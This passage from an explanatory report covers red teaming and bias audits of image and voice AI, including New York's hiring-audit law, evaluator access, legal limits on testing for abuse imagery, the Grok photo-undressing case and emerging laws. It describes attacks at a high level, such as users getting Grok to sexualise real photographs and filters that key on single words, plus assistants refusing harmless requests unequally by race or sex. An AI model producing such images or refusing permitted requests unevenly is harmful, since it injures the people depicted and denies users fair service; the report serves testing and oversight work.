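| 100 matched pairs | 12 and 18 | 6 points | just below 0 to 12 |

The last row assumes the same proportions of agreement and disagreement as the third. Pairing narrows the interval here because when the assistant refuses a question for one version, it often refuses it for the other. If the two answers were unrelated, the interval would be no narrower than with separate photographs.

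Auditors who compare many groups need to guard against false alarms. Ten groups can be compared in 45 pairs, and about two would appear significant by chance at the usual 95% level even if the system treated all ten groups identically. Auditors can reduce the risk by naming the most important comparisons in advance or by requiring stronger evidence for each one.

### Using both kinds of test

The assistant's refusal to answer about the photograph of the man in the doorway is a good reason to commission an audit. After the audit finds the 6-point gap, testers can examine the 32 pairs in which the assistant refused only the Black version. Perhaps 20 of them show someone outside a building at night. The testers then write new questions about such scenes to provoke the worst answers they can. They may find that the assistant sometimes calls the man a burglar, which the audit missed because it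 counted only refusals.

If the assistant refuses 45% of these new questions, the supplier would be wrong to report that it "refuses 45% of questions about Black people", because the testers chose scenes where they expected trouble. The audit's 18% is the better estimate for ordinary questions if its photographs resemble the ones users send. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the burglar answer because the average gap is small, since one such answer could seriously harm the person in the photograph.

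Fixing a flaw that red teamers find can also make treatment less equal. If they get an image editor to undress women, the developer may tighten the filter on pictures of women. The editor then produces fewer forbidden images, but it may also refuse to edit a woman's holiday photograph while accepting a man's. This risk is plausible because, as Balestri notes, earlier research on ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash found stricter moderation of female-specific content than of male-specific content. The developer should therefore measure refusals of harmless requests for both groups before and after the change, and check that it has not closed a gap merely by refusing the other group more often.

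Attempts to make the people in generated images more diverse have had mixed results. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) gave five image generators instructions meant to diversify pictures of five occupations. Some generators produced a better mix of people, some overcorrected into "unrealistic uniformity", and some barely changed.

Models that interpret pictures can respond just as unevenly. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) presents a method that reduced a measure of racial bias by an average of 48%. Two older methods reduced it by 17% and 10%, and worked inconsistently across models and types of question. A customer that buys such a fix should repeat the whole audit on its own product, including the groups and tasks that had no problem before.

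### New York's compulsory audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to enforce mandatory bias audits of commercial algorithms. Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

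The law covers few of the systems that red teams test. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) excludes the output of tools that only transcribe a video or audio interview. If a transcription tool garbles some accents and so lowers applicants' scores in a second tool, the law would require an audit of only the second tool, and that audit would not have to compare accents.

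Under the rule, an auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and must never have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the vendor or an employer that wants to use the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. A public comment from October 2022 on the City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* page pointed out that the first draft, which was looser, did not require the auditor to be a separate legal entity from the employer or vendor.

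The final definition still lets the employer or vendor choose the auditor. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that vendors may commission audits of their own tools and that the city does not approve auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

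In one of the rule's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb, called the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no action if the result is poor, although other discrimination laws still apply. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that the Trump administration is attacking the federal protection against practices that unjustifiably disadvantage some groups. Burrows used to chair the agency that enforces this protection. If it weakens, a poor audit result will have fewer consequences.

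Small groups make the ratios unstable. The same example has 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selects seven, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids publishing an unstable ratio but leaves the group without a result.

Missing data can matter even more. The rule's example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how far such gaps could change a result under the deliberately extreme assumption that all the missing people belonged to one group. If the 250 were all Black applicants, the ratio of 0.84 could be as low as 0.51 or as high as 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool had selected. The city does not allow auditors to infer missing race or sex data.

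For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 notices for candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used an automated hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the legal definition. That definition depends partly on how much weight the employer gives to the tool's score, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

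Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. In the earlier study's reports, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The samples differ, but the figures are compatible because one is a share of audits and the other is a share of ratios. If 4% of ratios were below 0.8 and each audit contained 20 unrelated ratios, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

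The quality of the audits is a bigger concern. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real hiring, and some auditors had filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores would be much the same for every group, however biased the tool was, so an audit based on them could not measure the tool's bias, even if the auditor was independent of the vendor.

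In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who reviews public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department responsible. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

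WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research division and a more aggressive commissioner. The firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Both accounts come from law firms that sell compliance advice, so their predictions of tougher enforcement deserve some caution. Even vigorous enforcement would not close the main gap in Local Law 144, which is that an employer can publish a very poor impact ratio and still comply.

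## What do these tests leave uncovered?

Bias audits and red teams test only part of what a system can do, and the untested part is usually far larger, because the possibilities multiply.

Suppose an assistant accepts typed text, photographs and speech. Its developer worries about 12 kinds of harm, knows of five attack strategies and sells the product in four languages. That makes 3 × 12 × 5 × 4 = 720 combinations of input type, harm, strategy and language. Testing each with ten prompts would take 7,200 prompts, or 180 working days for a tester who gets through 40 a day.

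The 180-day estimate assumes only one attempt per prompt and one kind of input at a time. Users can also combine text, photographs and speech, which makes seven possible combinations, counting each kind alone, and testing them all would take 420 days. Repeating each of the original 7,200 prompts 20 times, as the analyst did with the photographed note, would take 3,600 days.

Even a perfect result after 180 days would not rule out frequent failures in a single combination. If none of the ten prompts in one combination produces a harmful output, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If none of the 7,200 prompts does, the limit falls to about 0.04%, but only for the average across the grid. That average would be below the limit even if one combination failed a quarter of the time and the other 719 never failed.

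Software can send 7,200 prompts in an afternoon, but somebody still has to check the automated judge's verdicts.

### Choosing a sample

Suppose the customer pays for 30 days of testing, or 1,200 prompts. The testers could spend them in several ways.

| Plan | What it provides | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | One or two prompts for each of the 720 combinations | Attacks that work only some of the time |
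| Test the four worst harms | Five prompts for each of 240 combinations | Everything about the other eight harms |
| Cover every pair | 20 prompts for each of 60 combinations | Weaknesses that need three particular ingredients |
| Copy real requests | An estimate of how often ordinary use goes wrong | Rare attacks |
| Follow promising leads | Detailed knowledge of a few weaknesses | Anything the testers did not think of |

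Covering every pair is a technique from software testing. Sixty carefully chosen combinations can match every harm with every strategy, every strategy with every language, and so on. But there are 240 ways to combine a harm, a strategy and a language, so 60 combinations cover at most a quarter of them. The tests would probably miss a weakness that appears only when someone asks for one kind of harm, using one strategy, in Portuguese.

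A sensible plan would start with a broad sweep and keep some of the budget for investigating what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute does something similar with frontier models, running quick automated tests first and following up worrying results with slower tests by experts. But if the quick tests miss a problem, nobody orders the slower ones. The institute says it is an open question how well the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones.

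The institute also says that expert red teaming often covers a narrower set of areas than automated testing, and that testers usually try each scenario only once. Testers cannot safely assume that neighbouring areas will give similar results, because models in the institute's own tests performed very differently from one area of cybersecurity to another.

### Languages, long conversations and moving pictures

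Language coverage is easy to overstate. The testers of GPT-4o's voice spoke 45 languages between them, but they may not have tested thoroughly in all of them. Scoring is also harder in some languages. Judges disagreed, for example, over requests translated into Zulu and Scots Gaelic.

Translating an English test set checks whether the system refuses the same requests in another language, but it won't reveal harms that the English-speaking authors never considered. For instance, an image editor that removes a woman's headscarf could put her in danger in some communities, yet a nudity filter would not flag the image. Finding such cases requires testers who know the place as well as the language.

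Long conversations are hard to test thoroughly because they branch. If a tester has only three plausible things to say at each of ten turns, there are 59,049 possible conversations. Some harms also take longer to develop than a test lasts. A lonely user may come to depend on a voice assistant over several months, and a tester with a two-week contract cannot observe that directly. Testers can simulate it by supplying an invented history of the relationship, but they are then testing only how the model responds to that history.

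Sound and video also take time to play. Forty ten-minute voice conversations take nearly seven hours, not counting the time to write notes. Automated tools would help most here, but those that Wang and colleagues compared cover only text and still images, and Appen's large study had the same limit.

Offenders have moved faster than the tests. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. That was an increase of 26,385%, which implies about 13 in 2024. Some of the rise may reflect where the charity's analysts looked, but a test plan based on the harms of 2024 would have treated video as a minor concern.

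### The tested system and the one people use

Tests of a model without the finished product's filters, such as OpenAI's 2026 voice tests, can't show whether those filters would catch the weaknesses that testers find, or would block harmless callers. When testers examine only the finished product, a strong filter can hide a weak model until someone changes the filter.

Products also change after release. A developer that updates its assistant every month would release several new versions before one tester finished the 180-day plan. The AI Security Institute suggests new tests when a developer updates a model significantly, connects it to web search or other software, or lets it handle longer inputs. Even an unchanged product can become less safe, because outsiders keep discovering new attacks.

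Short access before release can limit what evaluators test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses but usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

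More time is only a partial answer. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change the model considerably during those 20 days, so the evaluators may describe a version that nobody will use. The obvious remedy is to test an early version at length and briefly retest the final one. Developers have a commercial reason to resist the retest, since it comes just when they want to launch.

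### What a tester cannot see from outside

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three levels. Their focus is dangerous capabilities in frontier models, but the levels apply just as well to an image or voice product.

With black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs. They may also get a version without safety training or with the filters switched off, but they can't look inside the model. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word and the filters' result for each input and output. It also lets testers retrain the model on their own examples. White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal calculations directly.

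The differences matter because refusals with different causes look much the same from outside. The image generator may be unable to draw the forbidden thing, the model may have learned to decline, or a filter may have recognised one word in the prompt. A filter like that is much easier to get round than the other two. A tester who can see the filter's decisions can tell these causes apart, and one who can retrain the model can check whether it is still able to produce what it refuses to.

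Seeing a model's output probabilities helps testers find rare failures. If a model has a 0.1% chance of beginning a harmful answer, a tester who sees only its outputs will need about 1,000 attempts on average to observe one, but a tester who can also see the probabilities may notice the risk on the first attempt.

People who can use only the released product are worse off than any of these testers. Its safeguards hide what the model can do, and request limits may prevent them from collecting enough results for reliable statistics. They also can't find problems before the public is exposed to them.

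Information can matter to testers as much as access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how common dangerous topics are in the training data for each language and medium, so that testers would know where to concentrate. They also suggest disclosing what share of the relevant range of inputs the developer's own tests covered. That figure would be among the most useful disclosures for a buyer, although it would depend on what the developer counted as relevant.

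Evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or details of a weakness, and the developer's staff must spend time supervising them. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and tests run on the developer's own servers can reduce most of the risk. That seems right for a contracted tester with a few trusted staff. These safeguards would be harder to arrange for a crowd of several hundred, so crowd testers, who have the most varied backgrounds, may continue to have the least access.

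### Pictures that testers may not make

Most testers cannot lawfully complete tests of whether a system will generate sexual images of children, a gap that arises only with systems that generate media. In the invented grid, each harm accounts for 60 of the 720 combinations. If the assistant could also produce pictures and these images were one of the harms, most testers would have to leave those 60 tests unfinished.

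In Britain it is a crime to make, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. A tester who gets past a model's safeguards has therefore made an illegal image. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for this material. People testing for something else are also at risk. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) warned that testers could commit an offence by creating criminal images inadvertently.

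The law can also limit testing for sexual images of adults. Since 6 February 2026, British law has prohibited creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent. A tester who uploads a stranger's photograph and asks a system to undress her may therefore be at legal risk even if the system refuses. Testers can avoid this by using photographs of consenting adults, but there is no equivalent solution for children.

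On 12 November 2025, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced a way around the problem by letting ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers. Parliament has since passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, whose sections 111 and 112 provide for a "technology testing defence". They cover sexual images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. Testers could examine both tools built for abuse and ordinary products that someone might misuse.

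Those sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give a minister the power to create the defence by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The minister must then authorise each tester, and may set conditions and charge fees. The regulations may make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. It is unclear whether the government has made any regulations yet. Testers still face the old legal risk until regulations are in place and they have been authorised under them.

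The government also promised that a group of experts would design safeguards to prevent leaks of illegal material and protect the wellbeing of the people who have to look at it. These risks are good reasons to be careful about who gets an authorisation, but they also mean the scheme will probably favour established organisations over a student who finds a flaw by accident.

The two sections don't require developers to test. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the reform but wanted testing to be mandatory. Another part of the Act may put some pressure on developers to test. Since 29 June it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for generating intimate images, with a defence for people who took "all reasonable steps" to prevent images without consent. A record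 of serious testing would help a developer relying on that defence.

US federal law has long made it a crime to produce or possess sexual images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones, with no general exception for safety testing. It offers a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them. That defence might help after an accident, but it would hardly cover a planned series of several hundred prompts.

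Testers are left with indirect methods, each of which leaves out something important:

- They can send forbidden requests to the prompt filter with the image generator disconnected. This shows what the filter blocks, but not what the generator would have drawn if a request had got through.
- They can study written answers, as Enkrypt AI did. A model's text is weak evidence about a separate image generator, and in Britain it is an offence to possess some written material of this kind.
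- They can check whether an editor will undress consenting adults, and separately whether its filter recognises children in ordinary, clothed photographs. If it undresses adults and misjudges ages, the developer has good reason to worry without anyone making an illegal picture.
- They can look at what offenders have already made. The IWF does this, and it provides the most direct evidence, but only after the harm has happened.

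The IWF's reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025. Each report is a web page, which may hold one picture or hundreds, and the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. The number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. None of these figures shows how often a particular product fails, which an authorised tester could measure.

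### Grok and the edited photographs

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real people into sexualised ones. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes users undressing children with a picture and a few words. It cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

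Another research group, AI Forensics, examined images from a sample of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, published between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. Minimal attire is a much broader category than illegal imagery, so the two sets of figures measure different things.

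This attack was simple enough to find without a 720-cell grid. Users needed no cipher, collage or mathematics, and a competent tester could have tried the same request in minutes with a photograph of a consenting adult.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. One question was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). By 15 January, X had said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator followed on 3 February.

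Regulators' coverage also has gaps. Ofcom (2026) said in its February update that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search. It generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person in private unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the main duty is to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom may therefore be able to act on an edit made on X but not on the same edit made in a separate app.

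Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X. X then corrected this problem, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. It is unclear who ran the tests behind this report, or when.

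Ofcom's published updates do not describe what testing xAI did before people began using Grok in this way. The testers may never have tried the request. They may have tested the model but not the version connected to X, where anyone could supply a stranger's photograph and publish the result. Or they may have reported the problem to managers who released the feature anyway. More testing would help with the first two failures but not the third. The case is strong evidence that the safeguards were inadequate, but it doesn't show how good xAI's red team was, if it used one. The data protection investigation covers Grok's development and safeguards, so it may eventually reveal which failure occurred.

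### Why a clean report is not a certificate

Defenders of red teaming can argue that its purpose is to find weaknesses while there is time to fix them, not to prove a system safe. On this view, a test that finds three serious weaknesses is worth the money even if a hundred remain. This is a good answer to the objection that incomplete coverage makes the work pointless.

The argument that red teaming is only a search for bugs is less convincing as a defence of how companies use the results. Charnock and colleagues observe that frontier developers increasingly rely on outside evaluations to persuade governments and others that a model is safe enough to release. A developer that cites a clean report as reassurance in a launch announcement can't fairly use that argument when something goes wrong.

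In an account written before February 2025, the AI Security Institute said the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. An evaluation provides a snapshot of one system's abilities and weaknesses, and the institute admits it is a long way from showing that its methods bring out everything a determined user could get from a model. It still considers outside evaluations valuable because they check developers' claims, improve safeguards and prepare governments for new risks.

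Methods have improved since then, although the one-week test periods suggest that evaluators often cannot use the best ones. A general certificate would also require agreement on which harms count, how rare each must be and how soon a certificate expires after an update. Testers can already sign a narrower statement, such as that a particular version, with particular filters, produced no sexual images of adults in 3,000 independent attempts of a specified kind. That result supports a failure rate of no more than about 0.1% for such attempts. Buyers should ask for the full grid, with the empty cells marked, to see what the statement leaves out.

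## Which standards and laws apply, and do developers act on findings?

Buyers have to ask for the full grid because no general standard requires suppliers to provide one. A standard for paid testing could set the method, the competence testers need, the contents of the report, and what the developer must do about the findings. In late 2026 there is plenty of advice about method, some about reports and little about competence, and hardly any rules require developers to respond to findings. Most of the binding law concerns catastrophic risks from frontier models, so it barely applies to an app that digitally undresses people in photographs.

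### Guidance on method

The main American document is the Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. It lists 12 risks, including harmful bias and abusive sexual images, and recommends red teaming as one way to manage them. The profile applies to images, sound and video as well as text. It is voluntary and leaves each company to decide how many attacks to try, how to score them and when to stop.

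NIST then began work on a broader standard for testing AI. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposed a high-level framework without prescribed methods, because the methods were changing too fast to standardise. NIST planned to write a draft and submit it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, where NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor. Suppliers can't comply with an outline, and the finished standard would be voluntary.

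The outline also helps explain why red teaming is hard to standardise. NIST defines "testing" as measuring a characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. A bias audit with fixed inputs fits that definition, but inventing a new approach after every refusal doesn't, even though that inventiveness is much of what the customer is paying for. A standard can specify how to repeat an attack, count the successes and check the judge, but not how to come up with the attack. The planned draft would also try to avoid the inconsistent uses of "red teaming".

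ISO and IEC have a separate project on AI red teaming, numbered 42119-7. Their standards are voluntary too, but a customer can make one binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract.

In July 2026, the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science jointly issued *Best Practice* for third-party evaluators. It covers only automated evaluations of language models, expressly excludes red teaming and does not address the interpretation of results. Red teamers could still use its advice to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. That check would have exposed the judges that missed most of the harmful answers in Gao's tests.

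The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, released in January 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, is close to a working manual. It covers the model, the software and infrastructure around it, and the behaviour of the finished system in use. This partly addresses the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the rest of the product. OWASP's separate list of the ten main risks covers instructions hidden in images, but both documents are voluntary.

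Developers have also written guidance. The Frontier Model Forum has set out its members' practices, and OpenAI hopes its playbook will inform "emerging standards". These companies have commissioned more tests than almost anyone, so their advice is useful, but they also have an incentive to prefer standards they already meet. Evaluators have their own voluntary standard, AEF-1, which covers the conditions they work under rather than how they attack a system.

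### Who checks the testers

There seems to be no widely recognised accreditation for AI red teamers. Training companies sell certificates, but these show only that someone has passed the seller's course. In other fields, an accreditation body typically checks that a laboratory can carry out particular published methods correctly, but such a body would have little to check in red teaming because there is no agreed method.

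OWASP has published criteria for choosing a provider, but applying them takes some of the expertise the customer is trying to buy. A practical alternative is a short trial on a system whose weaknesses the customer already knows, in the same media and languages as the real product. If a provider finds none of the known weaknesses in a voice assistant, for example, the customer learns more about its competence than it could from a certificate.

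Strict personal qualifications might exclude skilled testers. The best performer in the first version of Gray Swan's Arena was a lawyer, and a computer security exam would probably have kept them out. It would make more sense to accredit a firm's procedures, such as how it scores answers, keeps records and handles illegal material.

### What a report must contain

Several proposals would standardise reports. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that evaluators describe the context of their work, such as who they are and what access they had. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers could tell a brief check from a deep investigation.

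*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the developer and the public body overseeing the verifier both receive the full report. Businesses that use the developer's model would learn how it performs in their own settings but would not see the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a structured statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations.

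This would suit multimodal products, because one company often supplies the model and another builds the filters around it. The retailer with the shopping assistant needs to know that its filter ignores words in photographs, but not how the supplier trained the model. For now these are only proposals. Laws that regulate reports on outside scrutiny apply mainly to frontier models.

### What European law requires

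The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. Developers may do this testing themselves. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

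The code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Most large Western developers signed at least the safety chapter, though Meta refused. Signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They may skip this evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception gives developers some leeway because, without accreditation, it is hard to say who is qualified.

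The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out. Internal validity means the test supports the conclusion drawn from it, and external validity means the result carries over to real conditions. A red team that kept no record of its failed attempts would struggle to meet these requirements.

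Besides setting a figure of at least 20 business days for most evaluations, the code requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. This is a limited form of the safe harbour that many researchers want. It does not help, for example, a student who finds a flaw in an image generator by chance, without having applied for access.

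Image and video generators are only partly covered by these rules. The Commission's guidelines treat many of them as general-purpose models once training exceeds 10²³ calculations, but the presumption that triggers adversarial testing starts at 10²⁵. The code also focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Developers must consider whether other risks are systemic, so sexualised pictures or biased portrayals might qualify.

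In the EU, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, then require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. But the Commission has to decide to act, and a contracted tester's finding does not by itself set a deadline for a response.

### The American rules

No general federal law requires outside testing of AI models. California led the states with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes its approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The table compares these laws with the current federal order and a bill before Congress.

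| Measure | Whom it covers | Role for outsiders | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | In force |
| New York's frontier AI law | Large frontier developers | No compulsory audit | Takes effect in 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yearly compliance audit | Takes effect in 2027; audits start in 2028 |
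| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Government measures cyber capabilities | Signed in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the very largest | Introduced in July 2026 |

**Illinois** has gone furthest by requiring independent audits. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the Act creates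 no licence for auditors.

The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including whether it has followed its own safety framework. It is not a red-team test, and a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act does not specify a method for those assessments.

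Illinois is much more specific about the audit report, which must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the method and the information reviewed, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the work to take place on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

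The developer may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns allow. The audit provisions entitle even the Attorney General only to a redacted copy, which makes it harder for the state to check whether the redactions hide an unfavorable finding.

The auditor may recommend improvements, but the audit provisions do not require the developer to adopt them. New York City's Local Law 144 is similar, but under the Act, failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation, so a bad audit could lead to a penalty. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A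 $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers.

The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a frontier model materially contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three listed ways, such as helping to create a biological weapon. A product that undressed thousands of people in photographs would ordinarily fall outside this definition. The only part of the audited rules that deals directly with media is a requirement to state which kinds of output and which languages a model supports. A tester could use that statement to decide what to put in the grid, but not to find out whether anyone had tested those outputs and languages.

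**The federal order**, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary for developers and concerns cybersecurity. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing. The 30 days is a maximum, whereas the European code's similar figure of 20 business days is a suggested minimum.

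The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short. It also contrasts the order with the administration's more forceful step of requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government can evidently act on a risk when it wants to, but developers can't tell from the order what would prompt it to act.

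Outsiders have little chance of checking the federal tests. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, and suggests bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued and obtained 132 pages of records, but Marcus writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they disclosed the framework only "very partly". It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who takes part and what follows from a bad result.

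The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, may also be coming under closer political control. In November, the Associated Press wrote that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

Congress may replace some of these rules. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader AI proposal. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes what appears to be the same bill, which would require the very largest developers to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This would be the closest thing yet to official accreditation. The bill would also block state laws on transparency, auditing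 and incident reporting, so Illinois could lose its audit rule before any audits take place.

These American measures barely address ordinary image and voice products. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers one of the worst harms from these products, but only after an image has been posted. Online platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from a person shown in it without consent. No comparable deadline applies when a tester proves that an image editor will produce such images.

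### Do developers act on what testers find?

The best evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study by Casper, Singh and colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

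The researchers classified a minority of these, 211, as adverse, meaning that they were empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer and might amount to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding.

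Developers may have acted on some of the other 154. A company might fix a flaw without saying so, or announce the fix without mentioning who found the flaw. It may have good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed account can help attackers. The study would count both cases as lacking a documented response.

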